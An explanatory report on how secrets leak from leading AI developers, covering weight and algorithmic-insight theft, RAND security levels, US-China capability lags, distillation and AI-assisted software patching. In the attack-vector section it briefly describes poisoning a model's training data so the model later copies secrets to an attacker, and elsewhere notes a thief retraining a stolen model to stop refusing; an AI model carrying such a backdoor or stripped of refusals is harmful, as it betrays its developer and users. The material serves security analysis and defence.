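# Could AI let a leading developer keep its secrets, and what would that do to the race?

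## What leaks from a leading AI developer, and what would it take to stop it?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. At any given time, one developer or country (the leader) is ahead of the others (the followers). Followers narrow the gap partly through their own research and partly through knowledge spillovers, which are gains from what the leader has already learned. A follower may steal the leader's files, hire its staff, read its papers or study its products.

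A lead in AI is hard to keep because knowledge spreads to competitors. According to a commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, knowledge is "leaky", and when a leader in AI speeds up, its competitors often catch up sooner instead of dropping further behind. So far, mostly people have guarded the secrets. Security teams read logs, managers decide who may open which document, and colleagues notice odd behaviour or fail to. If the leader's own AI could audit code, watch networks and staff, and do research that once required hundreds of people to know the methods, much less knowledge might reach its followers. Whether that would happen, and whether the resulting race would be safer, depends first on what there is to leak.

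A mathematical paper on verifying restraint in AI development, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), offers a compact way to describe the flow. Write G for the capability gap between leader and follower. The leader's progress adds ν to the gap each month, the follower's own research takes away a, and spillovers take away δG, so the gap changes at the rate

ν − a − δG.

The leak rate, δ, is the share of the gap that spillovers close per month. If δ is 0.05, a follower 20 units behind gains one unit a month from the leader's knowledge, while a follower 10 units behind gains half a unit because it has less left to learn. Security affects δ but not a. The formula treats leakage as a steady flow, which fits some secrets better than others. The theft of a finished model, for example, could close much of the gap in one night.

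### Weights and insights

Training an AI model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and whoever holds that file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the first AI security framework from the American research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on weights because they concentrate everything a developer has paid for in one place. Estimates at the time put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a stolen copy would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that such models process). In Rodriguez and Harris's (2024) interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the framework's lead author, explained that a thief who runs the model privately escapes all of the developer's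 monitoring and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

The other asset is know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to "algorithmic insights", its term for the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may be a new model architecture, a way of cleaning training data, a procedure that uses little computing power to improve a model after its main training, or a trick for running it faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year.

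A thief who steals a model's weights gets one model that is ready to use but immediately starts to become outdated. Stealing an insight doesn't provide a working model, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had obtained this method before publication could have made each of its later language models markedly more usable, though it would still have needed chips, data and engineers. The same leak may therefore matter enormously to a follower that can afford to train models and hardly at all to one that cannot.

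The two assets also differ greatly in size. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that a thief would have to move about 2 terabytes a month to steal a frontier model. For insights, Dean set the threshold at 1 kilobyte a month, a tenth of the 10 most valuable kilobytes that a developer produces each month. Dean calls the difference a factor of around a million, but the figures differ by a factor of about two billion (2 × 10¹² bytes against 10³). Moving 2 terabytes in a month takes a continuous stream of roughly 0.8 megabytes per second, which a defender can hope to notice or throttle, while a kilobyte is only a paragraph of text. Dean's figures are a forecaster's estimates, but the gap would still be huge if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

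Weights are easier to guard than ideas, partly because of their size and partly because most people who work with a model need to use its weights but not read them. A developer can therefore put the file behind an interface that answers queries but doesn't allow copying. RAND's higher levels of protection also use hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machine. An idea can't be protected with such an interface, because a researcher who understands a method well enough to apply it already knows the secret.

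### How an insight gets out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how exposed an insight is. The first is its size and complexity. One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines. The second is access, since every engineer who must know a technique to apply it is another person a rival could approach. The third is the medium. The same recipe may be in code, in a design document, on a slide for executives and in its inventors' heads, and a thief needs only one of these. The fourth is observability, meaning how much an outsider can work out from the finished system's behaviour.

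How much a thief would want an insight also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it works on other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or somebody else finds it. Bulkier insights are harder to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's bulk and its value. For example, the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

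The risk of theft grows quickly with the number of people who have access. In an interview, Nevo gave the example of 50 employees with permission to read the weights, each of whom the chief executive is 98% confident won't steal them. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them steals is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 64%. A company can cut the number of people who can read the weights, but Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading American developer could probably reproduce its algorithmic secrets from memory.

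Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 attack vectors through which secrets could leak. These fall into nine categories and range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. The team searched the literature, held eight interviews and drew on 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while ten contributed in writing. By the team's count, 38 of the 44 vectors come from the 2024 framework for weights. Five of the six new ones involve someone watching, listening or talking: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, glances over a shoulder, the knowledge of former employees, and elicitation, in which a trained questioner draws out secrets in what feels like ordinary conversation about work. In the sixth, an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place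 the attacker can reach.

The experts worried most about human sources, a category that includes bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates, elicitation and former staff. They also judged that amateurs could exploit several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts rated what seemed feasible and did not count actual leaks. The panel had many security specialists but only one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety.

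Outside evidence suggests that the low-tech routes work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries where hired testers tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking around the office. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A more recent case is still an allegation. Federal prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room to capture talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

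AI tools could help prevent leaks, but they also create new ways for secrets to leak. A coding assistant that can search a company's whole codebase may complete a programmer's line with a technique from a project the programmer isn't allowed to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading developers already worry about this. An AI system that guards secrets also has to be able to read them, so it becomes another possible source of leaks.

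### Five levels of protection

How much security a developer needs depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 framework sorts attackers by the resources behind a single operation and defines a security level for each class. The 2026 framework applies the same scale to insights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | days | up to $1,000 |
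| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | 1 | weeks | up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, the company's own insiders | 10 | months | up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion |

Insiders are placed at level 3 despite their small budgets because they start with access that an outsider would have to buy. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 level 4 operations a year. The definition of level 5 is worded more cautiously than those of the lower levels. A level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most attacks of its class, while a system at a lower level "can likely" thwart most attacks of its own class.

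Under the 2026 framework, a developer can protect its weights more strongly than its insights, but not the reverse, because each level for insights includes the measures of the matching level for weights. A stolen weights file can also reveal some of the methods that produced it. In April 2025, Dean judged that American start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for weights, and thought that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get their insights.

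The first two levels amount to good office practice: encrypted disks, sensible passwords, and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal secrecy labels, codenamed projects, a ban on using personal laptops for research, and software that flags unusual employee behaviour. Defence contractors already follow similar rules.

At level 4, staff with access must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure and get approval for foreign travel. They leave their phones outside secure areas, are searched on the way out, and may log in remotely only from a few approved sites. A security team cross-checks door records, travel, meetings and messages to look for anything unusual. Level 4 also bans coding assistants that run on an outside vendor's servers. Level 5 bans all remote work on insights and allows conversation about them only in approved rooms.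 Only people with a government clearance or its equivalent get access, and some of them may be required to live on site.

The controls are organised around compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that each insider knows only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how her company's secret training recipe responds to different data mixtures. With no controls, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, a team leader gives her a summary. At level 3, someone with clearance for the recipe writes her a sanitised version, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two projects have never exchanged anything. Level 4 adds a second approver, separate encryption keys for each project and a hidden mark that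 links the copy to her. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Her request passes through administrators who are not allowed to read technical material, two researchers draft the answer, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it across on removable media under a two-person rule.

Research depends on questions like Dr Chen's. A leader that moves up the security levels by restricting its people will lower δ, but it will probably lower ν as well, because its own teams will learn more slowly from one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate the size of either effect, and their experts disagreed about the trade-off. The experts generally accepted that strong measures were needed to protect the secrets and would slow research, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. Veterans of intelligence work mostly called shielded rooms and soundproofing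 essential, while some specialists in conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

Experts also disagree about how attainable the highest security level is. In 2024, RAND wrote that for model weights, "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Some of its experts thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought level 3 measures would stop anyone. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that protecting insights at level 5 could take years of preparation and a government's help.

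Much of what levels 3 and 4 require is constant monitoring, such as reading logs, comparing behaviour with its usual pattern and checking every transfer between projects. If AI could do this, a developer might get more of the protection with less of the disruption. Dean's forecast relies on this possibility. In its scenario, a leading American developer reaches level 5 for its secrets in 2028, mostly through superhuman AI surveillance and security decisions, but it also has to isolate its networks, relocate researchers and share the secrets with far fewer people. The forecast assumes an AI capability that still has to be demonstrated.

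### Leaks that guards cannot stop

The RAND catalogues cover secrets taken without permission, whether through intrusion into networks and devices, bribery, coercion, planted staff or careless talk. Better security can reduce all of these, and in principle could nearly eliminate them.

Leaks through departing employees are harder to stop. A company can hold them to nondisclosure agreements and remind them of their duties when they leave, but it cannot erase what they remember, and many may not realise that a habit they picked up at work counts as a trade secret. How much each employee knew limits how much the company can lose.

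Other channels stay open however good the leader's security is, because selling a product reveals something about how it works. An outsider can infer part of a model's architecture from its test scores, answers and response times. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, as an example of an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. Followers can also train their own models on a leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. A leader could avoid all this by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would give up revenue, so the choice is more a business decision than a security one.

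Publication works similarly. Level 4 includes a review of papers, blog posts and social media, which lets a leader stop publishing if it wants to. The review can't protect what has already been published, and a developer that releases a model's weights publicly has nothing left to protect in that model. As long as the leader sells and publishes, δ stays above zero.

None of these measures can prevent independent rediscovery. Followers employ capable researchers who read the same literature and run into the same problems, so some of them eventually find what the leader found. In the gap formula, these discoveries are part of a, the follower's own research, so they would continue even if δ fell to zero. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. If a rival would find a technique on its own within a month, keeping it perfectly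 secret gains the leader at most a month.

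## How much of the followers' progress comes from the leader's knowledge?

Secrecy can slow a follower only as far as the follower relies on spillovers from the leader. If spillovers supply a fifth of the follower's progress, a leader that stopped every leak would slow it by a fifth, and if they supply nine-tenths, the follower would almost stop. Nobody can observe this share directly, but researchers can measure how far behind the followers are, and a few documented cases show what outsiders have taken from leading developers.

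### Measuring the lag

Most measurements give a calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates the lag between American and Chinese models from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on this scale. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare closed models, which customers reach only through the developer's servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

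The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty d, the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)).

CAISI (2026) fitted θ for 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It could then check the age of the American models with the same θ as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) made the same comparison for a newer model from a Beijing company.

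In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only hacking skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated an Epoch-style score for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026.

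| Source | Comparison | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, all skills | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, hacking only | about 4 months |
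| UK AISI | Open-weight models of 2025, hacking only | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models of 2026, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On the tests that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leaders rather than eight. CAISI found that V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics (97% against 100%) but fell far short on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages (44% against 78%). A developer can't prepare for a test it has never seen, which is a reason to trust the longer estimate. Kimi K3's lag also depends on the test. Scaling01 put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on a popular index that leans towards agent tasks and short coding problems, but on a set of hard mathematics problems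 it trailed an OpenAI model that was already seven months old.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage difference in test scores instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. Near the top of a test, a few points can represent many months of work. It is also unclear from these figures whether the gap is still narrowing. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a record low of around 3%, but seven weeks later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months as export controls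 and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

A follower may need longer to draw level than its calendar lag suggests. Edwards and Emberson's four months corresponds to a gap of 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because models improve in jumps. Just after a leader's big release, the follower may match a model that is only four months old and still be far behind the new one. This makes it harder to estimate the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. Scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Counting from Kimi K3's announcement, the projected dates imply a catch-up time of about five months on Moonshot's own trend and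 nearly eight on the trend for Chinese models as a whole.

All of these figures compare released models. Anthropic's staff used a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before its release, and scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models. If so, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

### What thieves and departing staff took

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details of the company's technology. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, reported that OpenAI told its employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, and that the hacker had no suspected ties to a foreign government. Helen Toner (2026), who was on OpenAI's board at the time of the hack and now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the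 Judiciary* that the attacker had extracted algorithmic secrets. Neither Toner nor Morris identified anyone who had used these secrets.

The clearest prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, who took large volumes of confidential files while working at Google in 2022 and 2023. In January 2026 a court found him guilty, the first conviction on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. Much of the material was about Google's own AI chips. Toner pointed out that chip designs, the most sensitive secrets of this kind, are of limited use to a thief who lacks access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to one Taiwanese company. The conviction doesn't show that a follower built anything better because of what Ding took.

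A breach at a supplier may have yielded more usable material. In April 2026 hackers took 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American developers. Toner, who testified two weeks later, thought that much of it could probably help train advanced models, though it was too early for a new model to show any benefit. The volume of data did not prevent the theft, even though it was twice what Dean thought a thief would have to move in a month to steal a frontier model.

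Staff who change jobs probably take more secrets with them than hackers steal, but the evidence on staff is thinner. Toner told the Senate that algorithmic secrets often amount to a few sentences and frequently move between companies and countries in researchers' heads. Few of these transfers will show up in lawsuits over departing employees, because a former employer can point to copied files or messages, but a researcher who remembers which approach worked leaves no such evidence. Even when a company proves that someone took a secret, it doesn't have to show how much the secret improved the new employer's models.

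None of the three thefts has therefore been shown to help a rival. This is only weak evidence that the gains were small, because recipients have good reason to hide them, a useful hint is hard to trace in a model the company would have trained anyway, and the public learns only about thieves who were caught or breaches that were disclosed.

### What developers give away

Followers have also learned a great deal without stealing anything. Google researchers, for instance, published the distillation technique in 2015. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much techniques common to the whole field have contributed. By its estimate, reaching a given score on a broad knowledge test took 7.5 times as much computing power in early 2023 as in late 2024. That improvement was open to everyone, but it doesn't measure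 how much the leaders gave away, because it also includes ideas from universities and from the followers.

Chinese developers now publish heavily themselves. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, describes an AI sector organised around open development and rapid deployment, partly because American export controls limit its access to chips. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model that scores 140 on Epoch AI's index, eleven days after the Chinese company Alibaba released one that scores 145. By that point, at least, Chinese developers had little capability to gain from the weights OpenAI released.

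This openness lets knowledge spread among the followers in a way the leader can't prevent. Z.ai can download DeepSeek's weights and read its technical reports, and Moonshot can do the same with Z.ai's. If one Chinese developer discovers something or obtains it from the leader, the others may have it within weeks. Their shared progress would then look like copying from the United States even where the original idea was Chinese. A leak from the leader to one follower can also become a leak to all of them.

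### How quickly rivals matched reasoning models

Reasoning models are the best recent test of how long a major discovery stays exclusive. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024 and the full version of o1 that December. According to Epoch AI, o1 topped the capabilities index for a little over three months. OpenAI's GPT-4 had stayed on top for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for as long.

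Google, which has plenty of chips, ended o1's lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Chinese developers were quick to produce reasoning models but slower to match o1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. R1 scores 139 on the index, between o1-mini (137) and the full o1 (143). DeepSeek's May update scores 142, still slightly below o1. Alibaba passed o1 in July, about seven months after o1's release, with a model that scores 145. The idea of reasoning models seems to have spread faster than the ability to build one as good as o1.

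Some of R1 was a spillover from OpenAI, even if DeepSeek's researchers worked out every detail themselves. They may have done so, since four months leaves little time to steal a method, understand it and train a model with it. But by releasing o1, OpenAI had already shown that letting a model reason at length works well enough to be worth the expense. A follower that knows an approach will succeed can skip many others that would have failed. OpenAI could have prevented this spillover only by keeping o1 off the market, however good its internal security was.

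### Technique against computing power

If the leaders are ahead mainly because they have more chips, then stolen techniques would do followers little good. Mertens and colleagues tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score y on the knowledge test and split its log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), into four parts:

computing power + release period + developer + remainder.

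The developer term measures a company's "secret sauce", meaning how much better its models score than others of the same age trained with the same computing power. In the main estimate, ten times the computing power adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so the researchers could convert any other advantage into an equivalent amount of computing power. For example, models from the latest period have an advantage of 0.69, which is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

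The developer term accounts for 14–18% of the differences between models, but it plays a smaller role at the very top. Mertens and colleagues attributed 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2, the best model of the earliest period, to computing power. The figure was 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the latest period, which used about 5,000 times as much computing power as Llama 2. Technique mattered far more for smaller models, where some developers got the same result with as little as one sixty-first of the computing power that others needed.

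These results suggest that stolen techniques alone would not put a follower in first place, but they are weaker evidence about how followers stay close behind. The study left out reasoning models. When the team added ten of them, computing power explained less of the progress at the top, though still most of it. The team also had to rely on outside estimates of computing power for the largest commercial models. The developer term includes any gain from training on a stronger model's outputs, so a company that distils from the leader would appear to have good secret techniques of its own.

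Chinese developers have stayed close with far less computing power than the leaders. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, scores about 5 points more on the index than R1, from January of that year. Epoch AI estimates that training V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, only 5% more than R1. GPT-5, which scores 5 points more than V3.2, took roughly 16 times as many, although Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. DeepSeek's progress during 2025 must therefore have come mostly from better methods or better data, but the computing figures can't show where DeepSeek got them.

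Informed observers disagree about how Chinese developers have kept up. Anthropic, which competes with them and wants tighter export controls, says they have exploited gaps in the controls and distilled American models on a large scale. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main factor and warned against policy that treats Chinese progress as mere theft, because Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative". Anthropic, Toner and Chan, who testified before a House committee in April 2026, all agree that a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back.

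### Why copying and rediscovery look alike

The gap formula, ν − a − δG, shows why a measured lag can't settle the argument. When the gap holds steady, the follower's own research and its spillovers together match the leader's progress:

a + δG = ν.

On Epoch AI's index, the leaders gain about 1.17 points a month, and the open-weight models of early 2026 were 8 points behind, so a + 8δ = 1.17. This equation fits a follower that learns nothing from the leader (a = 1.17, δ = 0), a pure copier (a = 0, δ of about 0.15), and every mixture of the two. All of them would stay 8 points behind for as long as the leader kept up its pace.

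Spillovers supply a share δG/ν of the follower's progress. On a steady trend, G/ν is the calendar lag in months, so the share equals the leak rate multiplied by the lag. With a lag of seven months, spillovers supply 35% of the follower's progress if the leak rate is 0.05 and 70% if it is 0.10. Nobody has measured the leak rate, although evaluators have measured the lag many times.

One way to measure this is to track followers' progress after the leader jumps ahead. A copier should speed up because it has more to copy, while a follower that relies on its own research should continue at its old pace. At a leak rate of 0.10, doubling the gap from 8 points to 16 would add 0.8 points a month to the follower's progress, an increase of more than two-thirds. This is hard to test in practice because each developer releases only a few major models a year, and its supply of chips changes between releases.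 Scaling01 noticed that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on one index since some time between August and October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could luck, a focus on the skills the index tests, or the fact that following is easier than leading.

A cleaner test would be for a leader to keep a model entirely to itself. If followers still matched it after the usual lag, they could not have done so by copying its answers. Mythos Preview looked like a candidate, since it brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat it. But two months later Anthropic launched Fable 5, which scores almost the same on the index. If a Chinese model matches them now, it will be impossible to tell whether its developer learned from Fable 5.

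A follower's strengths and weaknesses might also be a clue. Leading developers try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, so a follower that learned mainly from those models' answers should be weak at hacking. Kimi K3 fits this description. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible explanation. But GLM-5.2 doesn't fit, because its lag was shorter in hacking than overall. Moonshot may also have cared less about hacking, since none of the 35 benchmark results it published for Kimi K3 measured hacking.

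The most direct evidence would be in the followers' records. Researchers who discover a method themselves run failed experiments first, often many, while those who already know it go almost straight to the version that works. A dated log of training runs could therefore be better evidence than any benchmark of whether a follower discovered a method or learned it from someone else. Outsiders would need a defector, a court order or an inspection agreement to see such a log.

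Until someone sees such records, the lags are consistent with any spillover share from zero to 100%. A share near zero is hard to believe, because followers would have gained almost nothing from seeing reasoning models succeed, hiring experienced staff or training on the leaders' outputs. A share near 100% is also hard to believe, because Chinese developers publish techniques of their own, and Kimi K3 came first in a public ranking of models on building web pages, where it had no leader to copy. Any share from about 10% to about 90% seems defensible, though this range is a judgement, not an estimate. It includes the 81% implied by one formal model of the race, but also much lower shares, such as 20%.

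## Can AI find and fix the software flaws that thieves use?

Followers gain some of what they get from a leader through break-ins, which often rely on software flaws, mistakes in a program that let outsiders do things its owners never intended. AI systems now find these flaws faster than people can repair them. For a developer protecting secrets, repairing flaws matters more than finding them, because a thief can use a flaw until someone writes and installs a fix.

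### How an automated audit works

Suppose a program reserves space for a file name of 32 characters but never checks the name's length. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, which may let an outsider tamper with the program. A single line of code fixes this, but it is hard to notice that the line is missing from a program that may have millions of others.

An AI audit starts by mapping the code. The model works out which parts receive data from outside, since mistakes there are the most dangerous, and divides the reading among many copies of itself. Each copy reports possible flaws, but these are only guesses at first, because a length check missing from one file may be in another.

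To test the guess, the system runs the program in isolation, gives it a 40-character name and looks for a memory error. If one occurs, the flaw is real, and the system saves the input so that people can reproduce the error. The model then writes a patch that rejects long names, tries the 40-character name again, which should now do no harm, and runs the project's own tests to see whether everything else still works. A poor patch can pass both checks. It may block the tested input but leave the flaw reachable another way, or break a feature that the project doesn't test.

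DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this whole sequence in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), a later analysis of the contest, teams had to build systems that found and patched flaws in real C and Java programs with no human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. DARPA describes the 68% patching rate as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%.

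The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They produced 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java programs, and none for the six they had found in C, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The seven teams spent $359,000 on the final, or about $152 for each successful task, and less than a quarter of the money went on language models. The total of 54 combines the results of seven different designs, so a single system would probably have missed more.

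### Found, reported, patched, installed

Models have improved a great deal since that contest. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview on a later version of the browser, and found and fixed 271 flaws.

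Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public because of its ability to hack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that build or maintain widely used software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

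Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Outside security firms check some of the findings before the maintainers receive them, and Anthropic sends the rest directly to the maintainers. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious. They confirmed 91% as real flaws, but only 62% as both real and serious.

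Anthropic (2026) maintains a dashboard that shows what happened next. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, reproduces the dashboard's May figures.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

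Maintainers are releasing patches, but reports of flaws are arriving much faster. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled in just over five months, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these may be false alarms, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check. Tens of thousands of possible flaws had not yet reached a maintainer, because there are too few people to check them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The count of patches is probably somewhat low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But the count only shows that a repaired version is available, and many users may not have installed it.

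The figures are also disputed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Garrity (2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's own list of individual findings. In early September the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. These discrepancies are a good reason to distrust the headline counts of serious flaws. They cast much less doubt on the finding that most of the flaws are real, which is based on the outside firms' confirmation of 94% of the findings they had reviewed by November.

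OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, offers companies models that find, confirm and fix flaws before software ships. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* reports that OpenAI also now regards deploying patches as a more pressing problem than finding flaws. The company and the security firm Trail of Bits have therefore set up Patch the Planet, which helps maintainers fix the flaws that are found. More than 30 projects have joined, including the programming languages Python and Go. Google DeepMind has also concentrated on repairs. *Introducing CodeMender* (2025) reported that an AI agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with researchers reviewing each one.

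Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, the company's business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. The customers didn't have to persuade a volunteer to accept a fix, and they could install it as soon as they trusted it. The same is true of a leading AI developer and the code it writes itself, so the open-source backlog is weak evidence of how quickly it could repair its own systems.

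### Proving that a flaw cannot exist

However fast the repairs, a search can miss things. If an audit removes each flaw with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that a program with n flaws comes out clean is

rⁿ.

If an audit has a 95% chance of finding and fixing each flaw (r = 0.95), which is far better than the contest systems managed, it removes every flaw from a program with five flaws 77% of the time, but from a program with 100 flaws only 0.6% of the time. Real flaws aren't independent, and a defender can repeat the audit with a better model, but the calculation shows why it is so hard to remove every flaw from a large system by searching.

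Formal verification avoids the search by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. In the file-name example, the specification might require the program to write at most 32 characters into the reserved space, however long the name is. Engineers describe the program in a logical language and prove that it meets the specification for every possible input, whereas a test with a 40-character name checks only that input. A small program called a proof checker then examines each step and rejects any proof with a gap, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether human or AI.

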